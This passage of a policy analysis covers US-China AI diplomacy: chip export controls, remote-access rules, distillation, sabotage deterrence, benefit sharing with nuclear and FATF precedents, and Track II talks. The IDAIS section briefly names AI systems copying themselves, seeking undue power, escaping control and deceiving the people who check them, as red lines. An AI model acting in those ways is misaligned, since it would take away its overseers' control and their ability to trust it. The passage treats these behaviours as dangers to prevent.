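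Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting American chips in data centres abroad, as Moonshot reportedly did in Thailand, and the rules on selling chips did not cover renting them. The diffusion framework might not have prevented these rentals, because its quotas allowed countries such as Thailand to import many thousands of chips.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a new rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). They also need one for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and for many going to the United Arab Emirates. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion framework.

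The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in MIRI's timetable for registering chips, 750 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for ordinary business, but not enough for frontier training. It cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large order among connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

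Congress may go further. A scandal at Nvidia revived several chip bills that had stalled for more than a year. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three of them to the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

| What the controls cover | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips, sold to China | Banned in practice; the AI Overwatch Act would write the ban into law |
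| H200-class chips, sold to China | Licences available since January, but Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 |
| Chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Licence required above the threshold since 19 November |
| Tracking of exported chips | The Chip Security Act would require chips to confirm their location |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | No sales to China since 2019 |
| DUV machines | Top models restricted since 2023; the MATCH Act would cover most of the rest |
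| Model weights | No longer covered, after the repeal of the diffusion framework |

### The argument for restricting first

Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead over China that is "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. The eight-month estimate is based on past releases, so the gap can be much smaller just after a strong Chinese model appears.

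In chip production, the American advantage is larger, at 50 to 100 times. According to the institute, this shrinks to ten times in practice because Washington licenses some sales, smugglers bring in other chips, foreign factories may make chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent chips abroad. Closing these gaps and tightening the controls on machines could raise the advantage in computing power to well over 100 times. That would add several months to the lead, and action against distillation might add about seven more, by a US industry estimate. The institute's best case is a lead of more than two years.

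American developers could then slow down for longer without falling behind, and could move computing power from automated AI research to safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing. It also argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially.)

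The extra lead would be hard to obtain. If American computing power stayed the same, raising the advantage from 10 to 100 times would mean depriving China of nine-tenths of its computing power to add several months to the lead. Those months would make AI safer only if somebody used them to slow down. The present lead is long enough for the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, but Trump treats it as a reason to keep racing. The chip bills would be easier to defend as safety measures if they also required American developers to use some of the time gained for testing, but Eastland describes no such requirement.

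### The argument that restrictions come too early

The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues the opposite in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He says controls have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without China, and have given Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* similarly concludes that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

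Restrictions can also use up leverage. A government can threaten to cut off chip sales only while it still allows them. Afterwards, it can offer to resume sales, but the offer loses value as the other country develops a replacement. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticises an Amodei plan in which democracies restrict their adversaries' access now and leave universal participation as a longer-term aspiration.

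Beijing's objections are similar. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the meaning of national security, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). In September the Commerce Ministry said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told KPBS that an obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power. Amodei's September essay does little to answer that question, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

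China also has security concerns. Chen Yixin, the head of its Ministry of State Security, has warned that foreign AI can find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure at scale. An agreement that kept the United States permanently ahead would leave that danger in place, so Chinese leaders have a reason to object even if they take AI risk seriously.

### What have the controls achieved?

Chinese companies are short of computing power. In May 2026, The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks* reported that shortages had forced companies to ration access to many Chinese AI models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes Chinese executives saying the controls hold them back. These statements are useful evidence because they contradict the Chinese government's line, although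 the executives may be exaggerating the shortage to get more chips.

Meanwhile, Chinese suppliers are taking over their home market. The research firm TrendForce expects them to win nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21% (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). This is consistent with the evidence of a shortage, because Huawei can dominate a market and still be unable to supply everyone in it.

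It is harder to say how much of this substitution the controls caused. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its industrial plan for chips and its national chip fund years before the controls. But Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies' share of the domestic market for chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The United States imposed its largest controls during that period. The most likely explanation is that Beijing already wanted self-reliance and the controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy local tools they would otherwise have avoided.

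Lifting the controls would probably not reverse this. When the US government allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government at first resisted them and later let a few companies buy limited quantities. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were renting American chips in Southeast Asia, so companies seem to want the chips more than their government does.

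Smuggling is large enough to matter. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the H100 price given in MIRI's draft treaty, that sum would buy roughly 80,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Poor enforcement today also makes later verification harder.

The leverage from export controls grows if American chip supply grows faster than Chinese production, and shrinks if Chinese production grows faster. Suppose China has 10 units of computing power without American chips and would have 40 with them. Lifting the controls would quadruple its supply. If Chinese factories later produce 40 units and American chips would still add 30, lifting the controls would increase the supply by only 75%, and Washington would have lost leverage without conceding anything.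 The Huawei estimate suggests that Washington can wait until 2027, but it may not be able to wait much longer because Chinese toolmakers are growing.

The MATCH Act could shorten that period. Hindustan Times argues that the Act would speed up China's development of alternatives and take revenue from the leading companies. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that money helps pay for research. The ban would also affect older chips for cars and household electronics. At one common size, China makes about two-thirds of these chips. On the other hand, SMIC seems to have reached the limit of its current machines, so the Act might hold back its production for several years. The Act makes more sense for a government that expects AI to become dangerous within those years than for one that expects a long contest.

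### Should Washington be willing to trade them?

US officials have kept chip controls out of the AI talks. In May 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed them in Beijing, and in September he said the United States had taken all national security controls "off the table". China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting, held three days after the November rule came out, did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had curtailed remote access and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Trump has been less firm, and suggested that week that China could be sold Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

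This separation has worked better than Triolo's essay suggests. In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of controls, according to former Biden administration officials. In September 2026, China agreed to the incident channel without that concession, and the November rule did not prevent the understanding on military AI. So controls need not block small steps that help both countries. Limits on AI development are different because they would require China to give up its chance of catching up, and it would want something in return.

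Suppose a limit on AI would cost China 10 and the chip controls cost it 30.

| American policy | China's loss if it refuses the limit | China's loss if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The controls stay whatever China does | 30 | 40 |
| The controls end if China accepts | 30 | 10 |

Controls that are never negotiable may weaken China, but they give it no reason to accept a deal. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. For the threat to work, Washington must also credibly promise not to carry it out if China agrees.

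Washington has already traded restraint on export controls for access to rare earths. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration was avoiding new controls and sanctions for fear of upsetting its trade truce with China, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The truce guarantees American companies a supply of these minerals, which are essential for missiles, drones and many other products. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* criticises this deal-driven approach as erratic and bad for companies' research plans. The approach also leaves Washington less to offer for an agreement on AI safety, because it has already traded some concessions for minerals.

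The November rule tests how much restraint remains. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing should negotiate before the G20 summit in Miami and hold off on new rare earth controls, which would destroy the truce. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the first serious bargaining over the rule may well be about trade.

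The new bills would make it harder to trade looser export controls for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Today the president can relax most chip controls by changing a regulation. If Congress writes them into law, American negotiators may be unable to promise to remove them. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on freedom of emigration, and it did not fully lift that condition for Russia until 2012, about two decades after Moscow relaxed its emigration rules. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the president suspend particular controls when an independent body confirms that China is keeping an agreement.

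The order of concessions also matters, because China could use the extra chips it gains under an agreement to break it. Remote access is the safest first concession, since the operator of a data centre outside China can cut off a customer within hours. Exporting chips is riskier because they stay in China, although they go out of date. Chipmaking machines should come last, if at all, because they can keep producing chips for many years after an agreement collapses. The Treasury is well placed to plan this sequence, since Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, his department helped to write the November rule.

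Washington should therefore continue to keep chip controls out of talks about hotlines and testing methods, where they would only cause delay. Before any talks about limits, it should decide which controls it could relax and what evidence it would need before doing so.

### Blocking foreign access to a model

The June 2026 order to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's models restricted access to AI models rather than to the chips used to train them. It was a one-off instruction to a single company, unlike the diffusion framework's proposed licensing system for model weights.

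The Institute for Progress concludes that restricting closed American models reduces risk only temporarily. It estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Defenders would therefore have a few months to repair the software flaws such a model can find. The institute also estimates that AI's cyberattack abilities double about every five months. They would triple during an eight-month lag, so defenders would have to make new repairs with every generation of models.

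Restricting foreign access to a model is best suited to the first weeks after its developer discovers a dangerous ability. Even then, a ban on all foreigners shuts out many of the people who need the model for defence. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Power companies and hospitals in allied countries also need to fix security bugs in their systems. A better emergency rule would restrict general access but admit vetted defenders abroad, and would set an end date. It would also do less damage to the trust that an allied testing network or chip agreement depends on.

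### Action against distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer abilities without any chips crossing a border. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

American companies can start to act against distillation without a treaty. They can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but a blocked customer can move to a rival, so companies need to share information. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect them from competition lawsuits for doing so. It also argues that chip controls make distillation less useful, because a small model learns less from a much larger one.

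These measures fit the early steps because they protect a company's own product and put little pressure on other countries. They also make pacing more practical. If Chinese developers can quickly copy capabilities from the most advanced American models by training on their answers, they keep part of every American advance, and a wider lead gains less time. But the estimate that distillation is worth seven months comes from the industry that wants protection, and Washington should test it before basing sanctions on it.

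### Sanctions on violators

The United States can already punish companies that break its export rules, for instance by putting them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. As of September, it had held back from using this power against Chinese companies accused of systematic distillation. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

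Such threats may help to build the records that a treaty would need. Around the time of the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) predicts that exporters and operators will check their customers more carefully. Treaty inspectors would want much the same information about chips, power use and customers.

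Governments in Southeast Asia may come to see these records as a service to Washington. That would be a problem because these governments host computing power that both the United States and China use, so a limit on training would need their cooperation. If they had a say in how data centres report, and could use the records themselves, they would have more reason to keep them accurate after American pressure eased.

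Sanctions for dangerous AI development, as opposed to smuggling, should wait until states have agreed on a rule. Without one, the United States would be punishing China for doing what American companies also do. An agreement could list the penalties and specify who decides that a violation has occurred. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, would deny chips to states that fail inspections. A neutral country can enforce such penalties more easily because it can point to a rule that the violator accepted.

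### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The harshest proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that if a country tried to build AI that could give it permanent dominance, rival great powers would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage already exists, and that governments should make the standoff more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

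This kind of deterrence has one advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require rivals to sign anything. But an AI breakthrough, unlike a nuclear launch, may not be visible, so a government would have to rely on uncertain intelligence about a rival's computer code when deciding whether to attack. Suppose it expects a rival's success to do it 1,000 units of harm, and an attack, with the retaliation that follows, to do it 100. On average, it would be better off attacking whenever it believed the rival's chance of success was above 10%, so it might well attack a project that would have failed anyway.

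Sabotage may also fail. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and as training becomes cheaper, a smaller site could resume the work. The attacker would have started a conflict with a nuclear power for a delay of perhaps months. Triolo adds that Beijing might respond to an approaching US breakthrough by acting against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, instead of attacking American data centres.

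Threatening an attack early on would undermine verification, because a state that expects one has good reason to hide and scatter its computing power. MIRI's draft treaty allows force only as a last resort, after states have agreed on a limit and accepted inspections. An attack would still be extremely dangerous then, but both sides would know which activity could provoke one, and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely.

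## Which incentives and diplomatic tools fit which step?

Unlike export controls, inspections, common standards and limits require the other country's consent. To get it, governments can offer access to AI, tie trade to good regulation, bargain over several subjects at once, let experts talk unofficially, or train other countries' officials. Some of these tools work only once earlier steps are in place, and a few do harm if used too soon.

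### Access in return for rules

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three forms of benefit sharing. Leading states or companies can share the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and training methods), access to finished systems, or money, such as part of company profits. They can make any of these conditional on recipients following safety rules.

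The choice of what to share matters a great deal in a race. Suppose a trailing country has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs it 10. Ignoring the risk of disaster, racing is worth 10 to it on average.

| What the leader offers | Value of staying out | Value of racing | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | Races |
| 15 in money, if it stays out | 15 | 10 | Stays out |
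| The same money, but the country thinks there is only a 50% chance of getting it | 7.5 | 10 | Races |
| Technology worth 15 that also doubles its chance of winning | 15 | 45 | Races |

Dennis and colleagues warn about the danger in the last row, citing models in which shared technology narrows the gap and draws a country into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They also worry that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be worse off if the supplier withdraws them. After Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, few governments will trust a promise of continued access. A supplier can easily switch off access to a model that runs in its own data centres, which makes sharing safer for the supplier but less valuable to recipients. A guaranteed notice period would help, as would a rule about who may decide that a country has broken its side of the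 deal.

### Did the nuclear bargain work?

The usual precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections, known as safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them use it. The idea goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953.

Some evidence suggests that civilian nuclear aid can encourage weapons programmes. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern in IAEA aid projects since 1972, where help with the nuclear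 fuel cycle made a state more likely to seek the bomb. India's 1974 nuclear test, for example, used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied, as a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations recounts.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among the states that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a reactor programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it creates political obstacles. The country buys equipment from foreign firms, builds reactors that intelligence agencies can watch, and usually accepts safeguards, so others are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. Such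 a country is also more vulnerable to sanctions. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity, while Brown and Kaplow's result concerns the fuel cycle, which includes the enrichment and reprocessing that can produce material for a bomb. A country that buys reactors and fuel abroad still depends on its suppliers, but one that has learned to enrich uranium can carry on without them. (All the statistical studies share one weakness. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the help may not be the cause.)

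An AI model that runs in the supplier's data centre resembles imported reactor fuel, because the supplier can stop providing it. Model weights and training methods are more like enrichment skills, which nobody can take back. Chips fall in between. The order suggested above for relaxing export controls therefore suits benefit sharing too, with hosted access first and chips later at sites inspectors can visit. Suppliers should be very reluctant to share the weights of dangerous models at any stage.

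Benefits are also better at attracting undecided states than at stopping determined violators. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Wasil and colleagues recount that the other members suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021, but Russia protected it at the UN Security Council and the case remained largely unresolved.

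This bargain suits countries that host data centres or might one day train dangerous models. China builds its own frontier models, so it is unlikely to accept inspections in return for American ones. Some forms of sharing can begin without a bargain. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting now with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, and discussing the rest in a forum such as the UN Global Dialogue. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits if present trends continue.

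### Certifying whole countries

Countries can use trade to reward good regulation or punish its absence. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules meet international standards and whether its regulators enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme. It would not cover systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

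*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the trade restrictions. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Enforcement then happens by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. This should make it harder to excuse a friendly country, but it would also make it harder to correct mistakes.

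The threat of trade exclusion works only if the certified group is large enough. Suppose a country must spend 3 a year to meet the standards, and would lose 10 a year if nobody bought its AI-related goods. If the certified countries buy 20% of those goods, exclusion costs it 2 and it stays out. If they buy 40%, exclusion costs it 4 and it joins, which makes the threat stronger for the next country. A small group that imposes trade barriers too early may just divide the market.

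The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell which AI system helped design a pump, and the manufacturer may not know either. Restrictions on AI services, cloud computing and chips would be more practical.

Civil aviation shows how outside pressure can support international standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that ICAO's system includes incident investigation as well as standards and audits. Much of the pressure, however, comes from national regulators. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add new services to American airports. Planes have to land, though, which makes them easier to restrict than AI services, which can reach customers without being inspected at a border.

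### What the money-laundering lists achieved

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created to fight money laundering, is a closer precedent because it judges whole countries. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix weaknesses in their rules "within agreed timeframes" (FATF, June 2026). Its "black list" is for countries that do not cooperate. The FATF does not ask anyone to punish grey-listed countries, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, but foreign banks may decide that doing business there has become too risky.

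Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared financial flows around each listing with the flows they would have expected without it, and separately looked for a sudden change on the day of publication. They found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million for a country that produces $25 billion a quarter. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. Several earlier studies found little or no effect, but many relied on annual data, which can hide a sudden change.

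This is good evidence that a public list can pressure a country without formal sanctions. Lagarda and Verastegui themselves point out that it does not show that listing reduces money laundering. An AI list could likewise push governments to pass laws without making any model safer.

The pressure also falls mainly on weaker countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest losses in emerging and developing economies. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* reports that 12 of the 21 grey-listed jurisdictions in early 2024 were in Sub-Saharan Africa, and objects to punishing poor countries that barely threaten the financial system. An AI list might well start with countries that have no AI regulator, although the most dangerous models come from the United States and China, which are unlikely to let an outside body give them a failing assessment.

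Certification is therefore most useful late, once the leading powers have accepted limits and want to stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. Even then it would miss a lot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that governments often do not publish their rules for these areas.

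A gentler version could start earlier. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends certifying AI systems in the third phase of a longer plan, so that companies whose products pass can sell abroad more easily and spend less on repeated checks. Companies would then have a commercial reason to support common standards, and no country would face a penalty for being unready.

### Linking AI to trade

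Issue linkage means negotiating two subjects together so that a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Suppose a limit on AI training would benefit the United States by 8 units and hurt China by 3, while a tariff cut would benefit China by 6 and hurt the United States by 2. If the two were negotiated separately, China would refuse the limit and the United States would refuse the tariff cut. As a package, they would leave the United States better off by 6 and China better off by 3.

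China may need such an incentive. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about AI's political and social effects than about human extinction. Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, so they think a slowdown would keep them behind. Chan sees more common ground on cyberattacks and on systems that escape control. Cooperation on those risks already serves both countries, so neither should need an added incentive.

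Linkage has worked on a large scale before. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they included an agreement on minimum standards for patents, copyright and other intellectual property. Many developing countries disliked this agreement, but they wanted better access to foreign markets for their farm goods and textiles, and they had to accept the whole package to get it. Some later thought they had got a poor bargain, which suggests that linked deals may lose support over time.

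A quarrel over one subject can end cooperation on another. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country to inspect the other's forces. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, with President Putin citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues add that both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. Similarly, in January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay a vote on the SALT II missile treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but the American and Soviet navies continued their annual meetings on incidents at sea.

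Suppose the AI incident channel has a 90% chance of surviving the next year on its own, and the US-China trade truce has a 70% chance. If the channel also needs the truce to hold, and the two risks are independent, its chance falls to 63%. Some of this dependence already exists, since economic officials set up the AI dialogue. The Straits Times reported in September that growing competition had threatened to derail the talks.

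Keeping the channel's calendar separate from the trade talks would be safer. Linking the two should wait until the countries negotiate limits, when China would be giving up something valuable and a larger package might make the deal possible.

### What unofficial talks have produced

In Track II talks, experts from rival countries meet without representing their governments, so they can discuss ideas that an official could not mention without seeming to concede something.

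The best-known example for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants have included three Turing Award winners (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao) and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS lists four meetings with published statements, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people who check for such behavior.

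No government has turned those red lines into binding rules. But the statements show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific dangers, so a government can't easily dismiss the subject as the other side's propaganda. The verification paper by Shih and colleagues may be a more practical result of the dialogues, since the Safe AI Forum organises them and published the paper.

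The main historical precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought American and Soviet scientists together throughout the Cold War. At a 1962 conference in London, several of them proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could detect underground nuclear tests and so reduce the need for inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory, but the dispute over inspections continued and prevented a full test ban.

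Pugwash meetings also gave American scientists a chance to argue that missile defences would speed up the arms race, at a time when Soviet leaders saw the defences as harmless protection. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defences in 1972. Many historians give the scientists some credit, though it is hard to separate their influence from the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work.

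Unofficial contacts have helped with verification too. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists were working there two years before the two governments ran their own joint experiment. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments, which many American officials had doubted.

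AI researchers could do the same with verification devices, for instance by letting a Chinese and an American university each try to cheat the other's equipment. Unlike with Pugwash, much of the most important knowledge belongs to private companies, so their engineers should take part as well. Otherwise, academics could agree on a method that doesn't work on a frontier company's chips. These talks cost little money and can start while governments are not speaking to each other, but someone in each government has to be willing to listen.

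### Training regulators

Many governments want technical help more than new rules. The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An offer of training could therefore bring in countries that would ignore an appeal about catastrophic risk.

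It is also only fair to help countries before judging them. A country can't pass an audit of its AI regulator if it has nobody who can test a model. If certification came before help, many poor countries would fail for lack of staff, as some probably have under the FATF's lists.

Britain has the most relevant expertise to share. Burnham has offered to open the AI Security Institute to other countries, though 10 Downing Street announced the offer without naming countries or setting conditions. The institute already has Inspect, a software platform that governments, universities and companies can use to test models. If Britain trained foreign officials to use it, their results would be easier to compare with British ones, and a common standard could develop from shared practice.

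The country that provides the help gains too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that sharing test methods and evidence saves companies from meeting many different national demands. Sharing also gives developers less reason to move to countries with lax rules.

The nuclear studies are a reason to be careful about what to teach. Methods for running a test and recording the results are safe to share widely, but the detailed contents of a test for biological weapons are not. Sharing defensive information is often a good first step, even between rivals. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with China and others because a collision would harm everyone. Countries could share warnings about software flaws in the same way, once the software's owner has had time to fix them.

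### What middle powers can offer

Smaller countries can't offer frontier models, but they can offer expertise and a place to meet. Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, compared four countries' strategies to help the Dutch foreign ministry prepare its own, which had not yet appeared in April 2026. They describe Britain as strong on testing but, at that time, less committed to international agreements. France is good at bringing people together, Denmark has concentrated on using AI at home, and Singapore picks a few specialities and works hard on consensus. (Most of these policies are too new for anyone to say how well they work.)

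Singapore's approach is probably the easiest to copy. In July 2026 its AI institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers how to assess risks and how to build and check reliable systems. Such an agenda doesn't commit any government to a limit, so scientists from rival countries can work on it together.

Heijmans and colleagues advise the Netherlands to build on its own strengths. The country co-hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023, and it is home to the International Court of Justice and the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Its Clingendael Institute trains diplomats from around the world. Military AI is a particularly useful speciality because the UN's scientific panel may not study it. The courts could give the country another role, since a verification agreement will need somebody to settle disputes over whether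 an inspector may enter a building.

The Netherlands' one other asset, the chip machine maker ASML, is hard to combine with the rest, because a country that restricts China's access to chipmaking equipment will have trouble presenting itself to Beijing as a neutral judge. Switzerland, which hosts the next AI summit, or Singapore may be better placed to host US-China talks. The Netherlands would be more convincing as a trainer of officials or an adviser on how a treaty's disputes procedure should work.

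### Matching the tools to the steps

In the table, "evidence" means a study or historical case, usually from a field other than AI, supports the choice. "Judgement" means the choice rests mainly on reasoning.

| Step | Tool that helps most | Tool that does damage if used too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Opening contact | Track II talks, because experts can try out ideas without committing their governments, as the "black box" proposal showed. **Evidence** | Issue linkage, because a trade quarrel can then end talks that both sides need, as the war in Ukraine ended New START inspections. **Evidence** |
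| Shared science | Technical aid, because most countries cannot yet test a frontier model or assess the results. **Judgement** | Sharing model weights and training methods, because nobody can take them back. Help with the nuclear fuel cycle made states more likely to seek weapons. **Evidence** |
| Common standards | Easier market access for certified products, because it gives companies a reason to want the same tests everywhere. **Judgement** | Trade barriers against uncertified countries, because those without trained regulators fail first. Grey-listing has hit poorer economies hardest. **Evidence** |
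| Verification | Access to chips and hosted models in return for inspections, because nuclear energy programmes that depended on foreign suppliers attracted more scrutiny. This works for countries that need the technology, not for China. **Evidence** | Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres, because a country that expects an attack will hide them. **Judgement** |
| Binding limits | Issue linkage, including export controls that Washington is willing to relax, because China would want something in return for slowing down. Trade negotiators won acceptance of intellectual property rules in this way. **Evidence** | Handing over chips before inspections work, because China could keep them if the deal collapsed. **Judgement** |
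| Enforcement | Certification of countries backed by trade measures, because FATF listing alone cut financial inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. **Evidence** of pressure, not of greater safety | Sanctions for dangerous development before states have agreed on a rule, because they look like an attempt to hold a rival back. **Judgement** |
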